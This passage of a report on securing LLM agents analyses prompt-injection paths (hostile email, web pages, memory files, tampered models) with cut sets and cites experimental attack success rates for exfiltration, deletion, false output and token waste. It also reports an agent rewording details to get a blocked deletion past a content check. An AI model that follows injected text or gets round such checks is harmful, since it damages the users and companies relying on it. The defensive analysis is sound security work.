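If the rule allows permitted actions with probability *a* and forbidden ones with probability *b*, then FD is 1 − *a* and FA is *b*, so their sum is 1 − (*a* − *b*). The difference *a* − *b* can't be larger than TV, so the sum is at least 1 − TV. If the information looks identical for permitted and forbidden requests, a rule that allows 30% of requests will wrongly allow 30% of the forbidden ones and wrongly refuse 70% of the permitted ones. Reading the same information more carefully can't lower that total, so the rule has to use something else, such as the user's original request.

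#### Checking approval outside the model

Asking the model to make that comparison is not enough. Dong and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to distrust files created while it was using a skill, and to check them against the user's request. The attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%, but the share of tests passed on 72 harmless tasks also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%.

*AGATE*'s defence keeps a record of approvals outside the model. Each approval applies to one exact tool call and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text in a document or memory can't create an approval. The company that runs the agent can also approve whole tools in advance. A separate check compares the contents of outgoing calls with text the agent has read, to find data that shouldn't leave.

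The two kinds of check performed differently in the tests. In one scenario, a memory file falsely claimed that the user had permanently authorised certain refunds. No tools had been approved in advance, so the software found no such approval in its own record and refused the refund call. In another, the content check blocked a request to delete emails permanently. The agent then rewrote the details, and a later deletion request reached the simulated tool.

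The approval check is structural, but the content check has to recognise copied text, so rewording can defeat it. It also refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and five of the eight refusals affected legitimate reuse of text. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. They also haven't shown that the software reaches the same decision however an attacker divides up an action.

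The cut-set method should label combinations of steps as well as individual steps. A deployment may need to give an agent both permission to read passwords and permission to edit public records. The company can still prevent the agent from using the two together by putting them in separate sessions with no shared memory, or by making the harness refuse public edits after the agent has read a password.

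### When the attacker wants something else

A cut set applies to one stated harm. The office assistant's cut set {I,F,X} blocks all twelve paths by which an outsider could obtain the bid file, but some attackers would be satisfied with destroying the file.

Let D be the assistant's authority to delete files. The fourth path is then EMD: a hostile email enters the context, the model follows it, and the harness deletes the file. The assistant may not even need permission to read the file. With the three original paths, the combined harm is

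theft or deletion = M ∧ {[S ∧ ((E ∧ (I ∨ F)) ∨ (W ∧ P ∧ X))] ∨ (E ∧ D)}

The set {I,F,X} no longer suffices because the path EMD uses none of those three letters, so the company has to add D, making {D,I,F,X}. The set {S}, which denies the assistant access to the file's contents, fails for the same reason. It has to become {S,D} or {S,E}, since withholding D or E stops the new path.

{S,E} is more fragile than {S,D}. A hostile web page could contain the same instruction to delete, creating a fifth path, WMD. {S,D} stops that path too, because the assistant still can't delete anything. Withholding D should also inconvenience employees less than keeping all outside mail away from the assistant. They could delete files themselves, or the assistant could move files to a folder from which only a person can permanently remove them.

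Deletion isn't the only harm that outbound controls miss. The experiments by Dong and colleagues covered five goals:

| Attacker's goal | Result across six models | Would closing outbound channels stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send task material outside | 73.3% success | Yes |
| Fetch and run an outside program | 75.3% success | Only if the control also blocks the download |
| Delete an original file | 79.3% success | No |
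| Put false content in the agent's output | 69.9% success | No |
| Make the agent repeat work | 2.2 to 36.4 times the normal token use, depending on the model | No |

#### Corrupted answers

False output may be the hardest of these harms to prevent, because producing answers is the agent's job. On GPT-5.4, the attack put false content in the output 90.3% of the time, yet the share of ordinary task tests passed fell only from 90.4% to 89.6%. Those tests evidently didn't check the facts the attacker had changed.

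The company can't withhold the office assistant's ability to answer. Confirming new bank details with the supplier prevents a false answer from leading to a payment to the wrong account, but an employee who only asks for a delivery date will still be misled.

#### Wasted resources

An attacker can also run up the company's bill. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this through the material an agent reads. Unnecessary text can stay in the context, so the company pays for the model to process it again on every call. A tool can return an enormous result. Repeated error messages can make the agent keep retrying.

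The agent may finish its task correctly in all three cases. In the repeated-work attack by Dong and colleagues, one model used an average of 36 times as many tokens per task as before but passed the same share of tests. Checking only the quality of the work would not have revealed the attack.

In a simple version of their cost calculation, the agent starts another round of work with probability *q* after finishing each one. The expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − *q*), as with the worm's chains of infection. At *q* = 0.9, the agent does ten rounds on average, and at 0.95 it does twenty. Making the model slightly less likely to start another round can therefore save a lot of money, but it doesn't cap the company's bill.

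A fixed budget limits how long an agent can keep running. In the system designed by Chen and colleagues, ordinary software divides a job into subtasks before the agent starts and gives each a token allowance. Before every call to the model, the software reserves the most tokens the call could use, and refuses the call if the allowance is too small. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew the allowance. Interrupted work can draw on one shared reserve, which the agent can't refill either.

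If a job has three subtasks limited to 20,000 tokens each and a reserve of 15,000, it can't use more than 75,000 tokens, whatever an attacker puts in the error messages. The limit works without recognising an attack, but only if every call goes through the software that enforces it. A legitimate job that needs more tokens will stop unfinished, and an attacker who only wants to interrupt work may still succeed by making a job reach the limit.

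### Paths that nobody has listed

The method's central limit is that a cut covers only the paths in the graph. Adding one goal created a path that {I,F,X} did not block, and adding a tampered model created one that {E,W} did not block. Both cuts had been calculated correctly for the paths included at the time.

The table shows which of the office assistant's cuts survive both additions, assuming that each control works completely:

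| Cut | Hostile text steals the file | Hostile text deletes files | Tampered model steals the file | Tampered model deletes files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {E,W} | Stopped | Stopped | Open | Open |
| {I,F,X} | Stopped | Open | Stopped | Open |
| {S,E} | Stopped | Stopped only if the text comes by email | Stopped | Open |
| {S,D} | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| {D,I,F,X} | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

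Controls at the entrance cover even unforeseen harms if the attacker uses a known entrance, while controls on reading, sending and deleting cover known harms however the attacker gets in. {S,D} and {D,I,F,X} do well here because every theft requires access to the file and a way to send it out, and every deletion requires the authority to delete. Neither set would prevent a corrupted answer or a huge bill.

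A control that many unknown paths would have to pass is therefore worth more than one fitted to a known path. The office assistant's {I,F,P} was fitted to the first three theft paths. Only one of those ended in an email, and it happened to include P, saving memories without approval. Every path that ends in an email includes X, sending mail to any address. Of the nine paths missing from the list, {I,F,P} stops seven and {I,F,X} stops all nine. {I,F,P} still leaves the assistant open to attack, because an attacker needs only one of the two remaining paths.

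To use this comparison as a test, an analyst can set aside some known attacks, choose controls using only the others, and check whether those controls would also have stopped the ones set aside. Attacks on similar products are good ones to set aside. The test still overestimates the controls, because every attack in it was already known.

Closing one route may also reveal others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues observed an OpenClaw deployment in which the number of attack chains that did harm through a read channel rose from three to eight after a control restricted what the agent could execute. They didn't compare the same attacks before and after, so attacks may not have moved from one channel to the other. The increase is still a reason to search for new paths immediately after adding a control.

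When two controls stop the same listed paths at a similar cost, the company should choose the one that blocks more by default, because it may also stop programs and outbound channels that the analyst doesn't know about.
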